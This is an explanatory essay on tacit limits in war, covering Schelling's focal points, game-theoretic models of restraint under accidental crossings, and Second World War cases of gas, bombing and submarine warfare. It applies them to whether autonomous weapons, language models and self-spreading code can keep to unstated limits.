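# Tacit limits in war and whether autonomous systems keep to them

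## What a tacit limit in war is

A tacit limit in war is a restraint that both sides observe, and expect each other to observe, without having agreed it in words. Such limits make a war a limited one, in which each side refrains from using some of the means, or attacking some of the places or targets, that it could. Nearly every war is limited to some degree, not just the small conflicts in remote places that the term usually brings to mind. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, point out in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that even in the worst years of the Second World War most belligerents left neutral countries alone, spared some types of target and kept certain weapons in store. Within the limits, troops may still fight as hard as troops ever have.

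The modern study of these restraints owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957) starts from the problem that limiting a war takes some kind of agreement, and enemies struggle to agree. Their interests clash, communication gets harder once fighting starts, and a government that offers to discuss limits may look too eager for them. One side may even prefer to leave the limits vague, so that the other stays afraid of what a war would bring. Schelling argued that adversaries can bargain without talking, through what they do and what they visibly refrain from doing. He called this tacit bargaining and reprinted the article as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

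### Focal points and salience

Schelling developed the idea with puzzles before he applied it to war. In one of them, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. In his informal sample from New Haven, Connecticut, more than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Grand Central stood out, and each person could expect the other to see that, even though the station has no great merit as a meeting place.

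A focal point is the option people converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. This quality of standing out is called salience, though Schelling usually called it "prominence". A good focal point is also the only one of its kind, because salience does not help people choose among options that stand out equally. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

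In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders must each order troops to a line on a map with a river, without knowing the other's orders. Each wants as much ground as possible, but neither wants a fight. The armies clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap worth taking. Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the river, while the 15 who drew it elsewhere produced 14 different lines. The river did not divide the land fairly, but even the commander it disadvantaged could not count on his opponent to think of any other line.

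These results come from questionnaires filled in by a few dozen people, a sample Schelling himself called unscientific. They show that people can converge without talking even when their interests differ, but not how often armies manage it. Schelling thought that the limits in Korea and the absence of gas from the Second World War were better evidence for the possibility of limited war than all his puzzles. The puzzles are still useful as a hint about where to look for the terms of an unspoken agreement.

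Whether a place or object is salient depends, Schelling wrote, on the time, the place and who the people are, and this matters a good deal for machines. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might walk to the middle to find each other, but only people with mathematical training would look for each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Grand Central may have been the most popular meeting place because the respondents lived in New Haven, on a train line to the station. Finding the focal point takes analogy, precedent and some imagination about the other party, and Schelling suspected that poets would do better at it than logicians.

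Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, objects to the picture of war as bargaining. The objection is that Schelling assumed each side weighs pain against gain and would rather settle than suffer more than the stakes are worth, which leaves out passion and enemies who will accept any loss. Schelling later remarked of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, that the Americans had wanted to show they could bear more pain, "but they weren't rational". Echevarria adds that a single war can mix issues open to bargaining with issues that both sides treat as all or nothing, such as the return of prisoners in Korea. The objection weakens the theory's predictions more than the idea of a tacit limit. If two armies each stay on their own side of a river for years, and each plans on the other doing so, the limit exists however badly either government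 calculates. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that a line that seems obvious to one government seems obvious to the other.

### Thresholds and escalation

A threshold is the line between keeping a limit and breaking it. Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold. More bombing of the same kind in the same place may therefore not be escalation, while a single small bomb in a new place may be. Morgan and colleagues add that the threshold must matter to at least one participant, and that thresholds exist in the minds of the actors, not in objective reality.

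One example is NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army. For purely practical reasons, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one attack on an air-defence target. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had seen no cruise missiles in the war until then, so they took the attack for a major escalation, across a threshold that NATO had not seen.

Morgan and colleagues use the term "inadvertent escalation" for cases where commanders act deliberately but don't foresee how the enemy will interpret the act. They distinguish this from accidental escalation, where the act itself was a mistake, such as a bomber crew hitting the wrong town or a patrol straying over a border. In the sense that matters for machines, an accidental crossing of a limit is one that nobody in command intended.

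Some thresholds matter far more than others. A firebreak is a threshold that people see as different in kind from lesser steps, above all the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. By 1960 engineers had made nuclear weapons so small that the weakest no longer differed much in effect from heavy artillery. Schelling accepted this but argued that nuclear weapons were still set apart by a tradition that they were different, and by each side's knowledge that the other shared it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he made the same case by considering other possible limits. A limit of ten nuclear weapons would need a reason why eleven is too many, and a rule that they may hit only troops in the field would need to settle how close to a village they can be used. A limit of none needs no such explanation, and two enemies who cannot talk can both arrive at it.

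### Four families of limit

Most tacit limits concern one of four things: the weapon, the territory, the capital or leadership, or the class of target.

Limits on weapons are the easiest to recognise, because a weapon is either used or not. Germany and Britain both had poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other.

A territorial limit creates a sanctuary, which is territory that a side could attack but leaves alone. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China. A river that is also a national border makes an unusually good line because it is conspicuous both as a physical feature and as a political boundary.

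Limits on attacking a country's capital or leadership protect the place a war is run from and the people who could end it. When the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, it left Hanoi alone at first and moved the bombing closer only gradually. Morgan and colleagues use the case to show that the families of limits overlap, since bombing nearer the capital both widens the area of a war and raises its intensity.

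The last kind of limit exempts a class of target wherever it is. Communist forces in Korea fired on American ships from shore batteries but did not otherwise attack them at sea, although those ships were plainly part of the war.

The four families do not cover everything. Schelling also treated the nationality of the fighters as a limit, and observed that the United States could send the French in Indochina equipment but no men, and everyone would understand where its help stopped. But a machine is most likely to go wrong on weapon, place, leadership and target, because these correspond to what it carries, where it goes and what it hits.

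### Laws, taboos and red lines

Three other kinds of restraint look much like tacit limits and often sit on top of them.

A law has a text, and states are bound by it because they accepted it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical weapons in war, and every European participant in the Second World War had signed it. Schelling denied that the treaty alone explains why they held back from using gas. He thought it supplied an agreement that each side could keep if it chose, with retaliation in kind as the penalty for breaking it. He called tacit limits "legalistic" as opposed to legal. Like legal rules, they have categories, borders and precedents, but they are not backed by any court or statute. Governments on both sides expected China to retaliate if American forces crossed the Yalu, and expected the Soviet Union to treat a small incursion over its frontier as the start of a different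 war, though no law obliged either country to respond that way.

A taboo is a prohibition that people keep to because breaking it would be shameful or abhorrent, whatever the enemy does. Schelling acknowledged a worldwide revulsion against nuclear weapons, and called it a political fact that even those who did not share it had to take into account. He then set it aside to focus on what the two adversaries expected of each other. A government that sees no moral difference between a nuclear fireball and napalm can still keep to the nuclear limit as long as it thinks the enemy is keeping to it too.

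A red line is a threshold that one side announces, usually with a threat. The United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, and Morgan and colleagues cite the warning as a statement that both marked the threshold and deterred Iraq from crossing it. Unlike a red line, which one side can set alone, a tacit limit requires two parties and needs no announcement.

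In practice these categories overlap. A tacit limit can form around a focal point supplied by a treaty, or by a remark from one side that the other never answers. Schelling imagined two people in an aeroplane, one of whom says idly that if he ever had to find somebody down there he would head for the highest hill. If the engine then fails and they have to jump, both will go to the hill, even if the other person thought it was a stupid idea.

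The difference between explicit and tacit limits matters in practice to anyone who builds or commands a machine. A treaty article or a public warning is expressed in words, often with a map, and an engineer can try to turn those words into code. One common method is a geofence, a boundary stored in software that a machine is built not to cross. Because a tacit limit has no text, somebody has to notice it and judge that the enemy sees it too before anybody can program it.

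### The machines

Four kinds of machine raise the problem, and they differ in what information they have to work with.

The simplest system is the pre-programmed drone, an uncrewed aircraft that flies to set coordinates and does not choose its target. It has a route, a destination and sometimes a geofence, and it estimates its position, often from satellite signals. It has no information about whose land it is flying over unless someone loaded it beforehand, and none about what has changed at the destination since launch. Electronic warfare, which means jamming or faking the radio and satellite signals a machine depends on, can push a drone over a frontier while its navigation shows it on course.

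An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. It has live data from its sensors and a stored description of what to attack, such as a type of radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. Its operators may also have confined it to an area or a period of time. It has no information about why one object that fits the description may be attacked and another may not. Schelling noted that the ground a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the ground a hundred miles south of it. The difference lay in what governments would conclude from an attack on one side or the other, which no camera or radar can detect.

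Language models, AI systems trained on text, are in nearly the opposite position. A model may advise a commander or play a national leader in a simulated crisis. Its training text very probably includes histories of the Korean War, the Geneva Protocol and much argument about Schelling, so it can describe limits that nobody mentioned to it. But its information about the current war comes only from its users or its data feeds, which may leave out signs that a limit is forming, such as a target the enemy has passed over for three weeks. Salience also depends on who is looking, so only tests can show whether a model finds the same line salient as the people on both sides do.

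The last kind is code that copies itself from one computer to the next without a person directing each step. It can read details of each computer it reaches, such as the operating system, language settings, network address and installed programs, and its developers can make it act only where certain of these match. But those details are poor evidence of who depends on the computer, which could be an army or a hospital in a neutral country. The network, which both sides and most bystanders share, also has no boundary comparable to a river or a parallel of latitude. Once the code is released, its developers may be unable to recall it.

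Morgan and colleagues wrote in 2008 that it was almost axiomatic that weapons do not escalate, but people escalate with them. They added that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality will also let it cross thresholds faster. The axiom still fits a drone whose operator typed in the coordinates, but it fits less well when a commander deliberately releases a weapon that then picks a target the commander would have spared. The commander did not intend to cross a threshold, but the enemy sees only that it was crossed.

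That leaves two questions. Can a machine keep to a line that nobody stated? And what happens when it crosses one by accident?

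## Why a tacit limit holds and what an accident does to it

Some limits rule out a whole category, such as all targets beyond a river, while others allow a category up to some amount. Schelling argued that enemies who cannot talk will find and keep the first type, such as "no gas", much more easily than the second, such as "some gas". His reasons also help explain why a small accident can damage a limit so badly.

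### Lines of kind and lines of degree

Enemies who bargain only through their actions cannot explain the details of a rule. An army that wanted to allow some gas might fire it only at soldiers, only in defence, only in shells, or only after a warning. Schelling thought that many such rules might have been more impartial than a complete ban. But an enemy under fire from a few gas shells cannot tell which rule the army has in mind, and the army has no reason to expect the enemy to guess right. "No gas" is almost the only rule that each side can expect the other to think of. A single wrong guess may also spoil the chance of any limit at all.

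A limit must also give a side somewhere to stop when it is under pressure. In a negotiation, a person who has demanded 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold there, but if he comes down to 49, the other party will assume that he is going to keep conceding. Troops who fall back to a river can likewise make a stand that both armies expect, while a stand two miles behind the river looks like a pause in a retreat. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) illustrates what happens without such a stopping place with a child told not to go into the water. The child puts in only his feet, then goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

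A side that could gain by crossing a tacit limit may still hold back. According to Schelling, the limit's authority comes from what the two sides expect of each other, not from the physical fact that marks it, such as a river or the chemistry of a weapon. A government that breaks the limit cannot know what will replace it, or whether the two sides will find any replacement before the war widens. It also casts doubt on the limits that remain. A government may therefore accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules.

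Schelling suggested a way to test part of this. Several people sit apart, and each writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like. They win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that anyone who tried a more complicated limit, such as a maximum size of bomb, would match few others or none. He added that the exercise could not prove which limits would be stable in a war.

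The history of nuclear weapons is better evidence. In his preface to the 2008 edition of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and said that no one he had known could have imagined such a record. The record fits his argument but doesn't prove it, since moral revulsion and a lack of military need could also explain it. Schelling also wrote, in 1960, that if anyone used nuclear weapons in one limited war, the limit on using them would hardly be as powerful in the next.

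Lines of kind are easy to find because they are sharp, but that sharpness also means a single accident can breach them. One stray gas shell would hardly matter if two armies somehow kept to a rule of "some gas", but it would breach a rule of "no gas". Similarly, a single lost aircraft on the wrong side of a border falls into the same category as an air raid.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model restraint with numbers. Suppose two sides decide each month whether to keep to a limit. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one crosses it alone, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cross it, each gets 1. In a single month, a side does better by crossing whatever the enemy does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if the enemy keeps to the limit and 1 rather than 0 if the enemy crosses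 it.

But most wars last longer than a month, and a side that crosses now has to live with the response. Take the harshest response, in which both sides keep to the limit until somebody crosses it and then never restrain themselves again. Let w be the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. A patient government that expects a long war has a w close to 1, and a government that expects the war to end within days has a w close to 0. It compares two streams of payoffs:

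- Keep to the limit: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- Cross now: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Keeping to the limit is at least as good as breaking it when w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so restraint can hold if next month counts at least half as much as this one.

The payoffs are invented, but changing them shows what puts a limit at risk. If one side is losing the war, so that restraint is worth only 1.5 a month to it, it will hold back only if w is at least 0.875. If instead a new weapon raises the payoff for crossing alone from 5 to 9, the minimum w rises to 0.75. A government that expects to fall from power next month has little reason to care what happens to the limit afterwards.

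Repetition explains how two sides could keep to a limit, but not which limit they settle on. The calculation works as well for "no more than forty gas shells a month" as for "no gas". It is also consistent with no limit at all, since a side gains nothing by holding back when the enemy will not. Focal points explain the choice, because some limits are more salient than others.

### Accidents and forgiveness

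So far a side crosses the line only if it decides to. Now suppose that neither side wants to break the limit, but each has a 1% chance each month of crossing by accident, because a crew gets lost or a machine fails, and that any crossing ends the limit. The chance that neither side has an accident in a given month is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The limit then has a 79% chance of lasting 12 months and slightly less than an even chance of lasting three years. If each side's monthly chance of an accident is 5%, the limit has a 29% chance of lasting one year.

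Accidents also weaken the motive for restraint, because they leave less of a future to protect. The weight a government must put on the future rises from 0.5 to 0.51 with an accident rate of 1% a month, and to 0.55 at 5%. Above about 29%, even a government that values the future as much as the present has no reason to hold back.

The obvious remedy is to make the response temporary. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this for cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high by holding back production. Schelling had made a similar comparison in *Arms and Influence*, which likened limited war to firms that tacitly agree to compete by advertising but not by cutting prices. In Green and Porter's model, the firms cannot see how much their rivals produce, only the market price, which drops when a member cheats but also when demand is weak.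 The first slump would end the cartel if the firms met a low price by abandoning restraint for good, but they would all cheat if a low price brought no response. So they answer a price below a certain level with a price war of fixed length, then go back to restraint.

In war, the hidden part is usually intent. An army can often see that a drone crossed the border, but not whether anybody meant it to. The same logic applies, because the response has to last just long enough to make a deliberate crossing a net loss. For example, if a government with a w of 0.9 crosses, it gains 2 this month and then loses 2 in each month of the response. In today's terms, a one-month response takes away only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the government still comes out ahead, and it takes a two-month response to raise the loss to 3.42 and outweigh the gain.

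Frequent accidents call for a longer response, which is the opposite of what one might hope. Let s be the chance that a month passes without an accident on either side. Leaving out the damage that the accidents themselves do, a response of T months deters deliberate crossing when

(2s − 1)(w + w² + … + w^T) ≥ 1.

As accidents become more frequent, s falls and T has to rise. A side that keeps to the limit is likely to suffer the response anyway, so it has less to lose by crossing it. The results below are for w = 0.9.

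| Monthly accident rate per side | Chance of lasting a year if any crossing ends the limit | Months of response needed | Share of months with the limit in force, using that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 2 | 96% |
| 5% | 29% | 2 | 84% |
| 20% | under 1% | 5 | 36% |
| 25% | under 1% | 21 | 10% |

Forgiveness helps a lot when accidents are rare but very little when they are common. Its drawback is that every suspension of the limit in this game punishes an accident, and both governments may know this. Green and Porter's model has the same feature, since no firm in it cheats and every price war follows a slump. The governments must still carry out the suspension, because deliberate crossings would become worthwhile if accidents went unpunished.

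People may not be as forgiving as this remedy requires. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study that recreated Green and Porter's assumptions, found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. Laboratory markets differ greatly from war, in which officials can telephone each other or wait for an inquiry, but an angry government may still not restore a limit on schedule.

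Schelling's argument gives a further reason for doubt, because a temporary response needs a limit to return to. A river can still serve as a limit after someone has crossed it, but the nuclear limit consists largely of an unbroken record of non-use, which cannot be restored by waiting two months.

### Inferring intent from a crossing

A government need not treat all crossings alike if it can judge which were deliberate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far one crossing should move that judgement. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy has decided to cross, in which case a crossing is certain. If the enemy has not decided to cross, there is a 1% chance of an accidental crossing. After one crossing, the probability that it was deliberate is

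0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84.

If accidents have a 30% chance instead, the result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.15. The government should then stay fairly calm about an event that should nearly convince it in the earlier case.

When accidents are frequent, each crossing is less alarming, but it is also weaker evidence that the enemy has abandoned the limit. With a 30% accident rate, it takes four crossings in four months to raise the probability that the enemy has done so to 87%, roughly the level a single crossing produced when accidents were rare. An enemy who has abandoned the limit can use those months to keep crossing it before the other side becomes that confident.

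That figure assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful for machines. Fifty drones that run the same software, or fly through the same jamming, can all go wrong on one night. A government that treats these as fifty separate accidents will decide that they can't be a coincidence and that the enemy has attacked, when there was only one fault.

The starting figure of 5% may also be too low. If accidental crossings are so common that the enemy can pass off a deliberate one as a malfunction, deliberate crossings become less risky, and a government has reason to suspect more of them. With a starting suspicion of 20%, one crossing at the 30% accident rate raises the probability to 45%, compared with 15% from a starting suspicion of 5%. A third party may also be responsible, in which case the government has to work out who crossed the line before it can ask whether they meant to. In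 her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter points out that arms now include computer viruses and social media bots, and that governments have to compete for attention with thousands of other individuals and organisations.

How a government should act on 15% or 84% depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ignoring a deliberate crossing is four times as bad as retaliating for an accident, it should retaliate only when the probability that the crossing was deliberate is above one in five, so it should hold back at 15%. If ignoring a deliberate crossing is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to one in eleven, and it should retaliate at both 15% and 84%. Ignoring a deliberate attack on a capital or on nuclear forces may well be that bad, so a government might retaliate for such an attack even when accidents are common.

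A government may also respond for reasons that have little to do with intent. *Arms and Influence* distinguishes military pressure to respond from the wish to answer a breach because it is a breach. In Schelling's view, China entered the Korean War mainly under military pressure, to keep the American army from conquering all of Korea. Israel's reasons for using aircraft against Syrian artillery in late 1964 were different. The artillery had often fired on Israeli outposts and drawn ground fire in return, but this time it had fired on civilians. Schelling had heard that one important reason for using aircraft was that a serious departure from routine deserved one in return.

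A single drone that strays across a limit rarely changes the military position, so most of the pressure to respond comes from the breach itself. Schelling thought that a government considers what it would tacitly accept by doing nothing. It may therefore feel obliged to respond even to a crossing it believes was an accident, unless the other side admits the mistake and pulls back.

### Limits between sides that are unsure of each other

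In the repeated game, each side knows what the other wants. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, dropped that assumption and asked when a conflict, once started, will stay limited. They call a line salient only if both sides know for certain whether anyone has crossed it and crossing it would be a substantial escalation.

Their game has two players, Challenger and Defender. Challenger decides whether to start a conflict. If it does, Defender can give in, respond at the same level, or escalate across the line. If Defender responds at the same level, Challenger can stop there, which keeps the conflict limited, or escalate. If Challenger escalates, Defender must choose between backing down and all-out conflict.

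If the players know each other's preferences, and Challenger prefers peace to a limited conflict, then no limited conflict happens. Challenger either does nothing or starts a conflict because it knows that Defender will give in at once. Limited conflict is most likely when Challenger wrongly bets that Defender will not resist. Resistance shows that Defender is willing to fight at the lower level, and if such a Defender is probably willing to fight at the higher level too, Challenger has good reason to stop.

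A fairly small chance that the other side would match an escalation can be enough to hold a limit, as Kilgour and Zagare's illustrative payoffs show. For a Challenger that would rather fight an all-out war than back down, a limited conflict is worth 40, winning by escalation 45, and all-out conflict 25. If q is the chance that Defender would match an escalation, Challenger keeps the conflict limited when 40 ≥ 25q + 45(1 − q), that is, when q is at least one in four.

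As examples, Kilgour and Zagare cite France's retreat from Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis. These cases fit the pattern in hindsight, but the model could not have predicted them, because whenever it allows a limited conflict, it also allows an outcome without one that is equally consistent with rational play.

Every move in this game is a choice, and accidents would change how each side interprets the other's moves. If Defender's response might have been a malfunction, Challenger learns less from it about what Defender is willing to do and has less reason to stop. A high accident rate therefore makes a firm response less convincing, though it also makes an enemy's crossing of the limit less alarming.

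### Risk as a threat

Schelling thought the risk of losing control, though a danger, could also be used as a threat. An ordinary threat is a promise to do something terrible if the enemy crosses a line, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would choose to do it. Schelling's alternative was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. For example, a driver with an armed hitchhiker in the car can press the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver would never choose to crash, but both of them know that a crash might happen anyway at that speed.

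He thought limited war works in a similar way, because it raises the chance of a general war that neither side wants. He likened the Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion increasing as the enemy moved from wire to wire. A government that was losing a limited war might even want to raise the risk.

On this view, some chance of an accident could help a limit hold, because it makes approaching the limit dangerous. But this works only if the danger rises when the enemy presses forward and falls when he stops. A machine that strays over a border at the same rate whatever the enemy does gives him no reason to hold back.

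Schelling also worked out when such a threat is not worth making. A watchdog fierce enough to deter trespassers may also bite people who never trespass. Let π be the chance that the dog bites a trespasser, and aπ the chance that it bites an innocent passer-by. If deterring trespassers is worth 1 to the owner and an accidental bite costs him Y, the threat pays only when

(1 − aπ) − aπY > 0, or π < 1/[a(1 + Y)].

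Suppose Y is 9 and trespassers ignore any dog with a π below 0.3. If a is 0.2, a dog is worth keeping with a π as high as 0.5, so it can also deter trespassers. If a is 0.5, a dog is worth keeping only if π is below 0.2, which is too low to deter them. The same calculation applies to a weapon that sometimes fires at the wrong people.

Kilgour and Zagare are sceptical of the whole idea. They object that its supporters never specified how events would slip out of control, and that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War. That caution is ambiguous evidence, since leaders who feared losing control would also have been cautious. It is clearer evidence against the suggestion that governments deliberately raise the risk to win.

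The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a conflict within Schelling's own work. In 1961 Schelling published a book with Morton Halperin about how to keep military technology from dragging the superpowers into a war neither wanted. That July, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to raise the shared risk, not to destroy targets. Gavin points out that the Soviets might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of a general attack. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later asked how the other side was supposed to reply. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and then the Americans would use twelve.

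Nitze's complaint weakens the memo more than it weakens Schelling's account of tacit limits. A message sent with three nuclear explosions depends on their number, and no clear line separates three from six. Schelling's own argument about gas gives good reason to expect the enemy to misread that message.

### Whether a machine has to understand the line

Some writers on autonomous weapons have a more basic worry than accident rates, which is that a machine without political context is bound to break limits it cannot recognise. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes hiding with his team near the Afghan border when a girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats and reported their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Nobody in the team suggested shooting her. Scharre argues that the law of war would have allowed it, because she was taking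 part in the fighting, and that a robot built only to follow the law would have shot her.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer worry about two swarms of armed machines facing each other in a crisis. Each reacts to the other faster than people can intervene, so a misread signal or a malfunction could start a battle. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz shares the concern about speed, but he also expects commanders to be wary of weapons they might not be able to control.

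A machine can keep to a tacit limit without understanding it. The strongest argument that it will cross the limit is that the limit exists only in what two sides expect of each other, and a machine has no access to those expectations. But American bomber crews in Korea did not need to understand Chinese politics to stay south of the Yalu; they needed an order and a river they could find. Similarly, a commander who understands the limit can have a machine follow it, for instance through a geofence or a list of excluded targets.

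Schelling's reasoning supports this reply. The limits most likely to last are simple, conspicuous and all-or-none, and these are also among the easiest to turn into instructions. "No gas" needs no software, because a drone that carries no gas cannot use any. Limits of degree would often be harder to program, but enemies seldom settle on them. A machine also has no anger or ambition that could lead it to cross a limit.

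The reply is weaker while a limit is still forming. If the enemy has begun to spare power stations and the commander decides to do the same, a weapon already in the air with power stations on its target list will attack them unless someone can send it new instructions. Scharre's team faced an even harder kind of limit, which nobody had put into words before they needed it. A correct rule also doesn't stop jamming from pushing a drone off course, but that is a failure of navigation, not of political understanding, and human crews get lost too.

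Political context matters most when the enemy crosses a limit. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Scharre says a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

A weapon that automatically fires at whatever crosses a line responds to every crossing as if it were deliberate, even when the evidence suggests only a 15% probability that it was. If both sides have such weapons, one accident can start an exchange of fire before either government has asked whether the other meant it.

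## How human forces kept and broke tacit limits

Pilots and ships' captains crossed tacit limits by mistake long before autonomous weapons existed. They got lost, mistook one airfield for another and bombed the wrong city. The enemy sometimes hit back within a day and sometimes did nothing, in which case the limit survived. Autonomous systems should be judged against this record rather than against perfect obedience.

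In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both wanted to restrain in 1939: poison gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. The limit on submarines lasted weeks, the limit on bombing about a year, and the limit on gas the whole war. Legro developed the comparison in a book, *Cooperation under Fire* (1995).

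All three limits were partly explicit. Treaties covered gas and submarines, and the two governments reached an understanding on bombing when the war began. The limits were also partly tacit, because each side had to judge from the other's conduct whether a limit still held and whether a breach was deliberate.

### Gas that escaped

In the Second World War, neither Britain nor Germany would use gas unless the other did. Soldiers in the field had little need to interpret this limit, because both sides held their gas in reserve and left the decision to use it to their top leaders.

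The tacit limit on gas came under strain in the first month of the war. In September 1939 Polish troops defended a bridge at Jaslo with mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, and killed or injured several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered this, though Legro thinks the assumption was based more on hope than on analysis. General Halder quickly stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the episode as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen, but took the matter no further.

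The worst accident happened at Bari, a port in southern Italy, in December 1943. German bombers hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and accounts differ on how many of them the gas killed.

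Nobody at Bari had used gas as a weapon, but the Allies could have blamed Germany, and Germany could have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies were about to use it. The Allies censored the news and had doctors describe the wounds only in general terms. When they could not keep the secret, their military chiefs prepared a statement that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did so first, but were fully ready to retaliate. Germany did not respond with gas.

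Legro also tells of a German shell that hit an Allied chemical store at Anzio, where Allied troops had landed in January 1944. A cloud drifted towards the German lines, the Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him. The story rests on one British official's later recollection, so it is weaker evidence than Bari. If it is true, it shows that a prompt message can persuade an enemy that a release was accidental, even though the German officer would have been at a disadvantage if the message had been a lie.

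Deterrence, the fear that the enemy would reply in kind, explains much of why the limit held. In 1942 the British had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The army preferred to ignore them, because retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. Japan did use gas on the Chinese, who had little means of replying in kind.

Deterrence does not fully explain this restraint. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan. They also resisted using gas against Germany, partly because gas bombs would have taken up room that the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted for explosives and incendiaries. Fear of retaliation and dislike of the weapon both encouraged restraint, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

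### The bombs on London and the raid on Berlin

By August 1940 little was left of the limit on bombing. British bombers had struck Mönchengladbach, a town in western Germany, on the night of 11 May, possibly without authority, and the British government approved a wider campaign on 15 May. Germany did not retaliate against Britain. According to one German general, Hitler assumed that somebody had panicked during the Battle of France or that the RAF had acted on its own. The one remaining limit was that neither side bombed the other's capital.

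German crews received this limit as an order from Hitler not to bomb London. On the night of 24 August, twelve bombers set out for aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of the city, overshot them and dropped their bombs on London. They did light damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious, and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, sent the crews to the infantry. The next day Churchill ordered a reprisal, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Both sides launched more raids, and on 7 September the Luftwaffe began the mass bombing of London.

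This is the best-known case of an accident that destroyed a limit, but the accident may have mattered less than the story suggests. Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake, since a government that had decided to bomb London would hardly have begun with twelve aircraft. According to an uncorroborated account, the British also knew of Hitler's order from intercepted messages. On 20 July, five weeks before the stray bombs fell, Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin and given 1 September as a planning date. He wanted to be able to answer an attack on London, but Legro suspects that he did not mean to wait for one. If so, the accident gave him an occasion for the raid and brought it forward by a week.

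A different explanation is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's fighter bases and towards London. The bombers did shift to London in September, which helped Britain. But there is little direct evidence that he planned this, and the fighter force was in much better shape on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

The order also left crews very little room for error. It let them attack targets twenty miles from London at night, although London was off limits and bombers then often missed by more than that. A commander who cared above all about sparing the city would have kept his bombers much further away.

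### Submarines and passenger ships

Rules that the main naval powers reaffirmed in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant or passenger ship before ensuring the safety of the people on board. Hitler wanted German submarines to follow these rules because he still hoped to avoid a serious war with Britain. German captains sailed with orders to follow them, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September 1939.

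That same evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, killing more than 110 people. Its captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said that he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Legro thinks it unlikely that Lemp knowingly attacked a liner, but he does not attribute the mistake to chance. The night was clear, the submarine was in no danger, and it came close enough to see that the ship had no guns. But the German submarine force had trained its captains for years to attack merchant shipping and never miss an opportunity, and it had to explain the rules of restraint to them in August, on the eve of war.

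Hitler and the head of his navy were sure that no German submarine could have sunk the Athenia. They learned the truth only when Lemp, the submarine's captain, came home at the end of September 1939, so they could not have admitted the mistake in time even if they had wanted to. Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the rules. German officers then cited these measures as a reason to drop restraint altogether, and by October they had largely done so.

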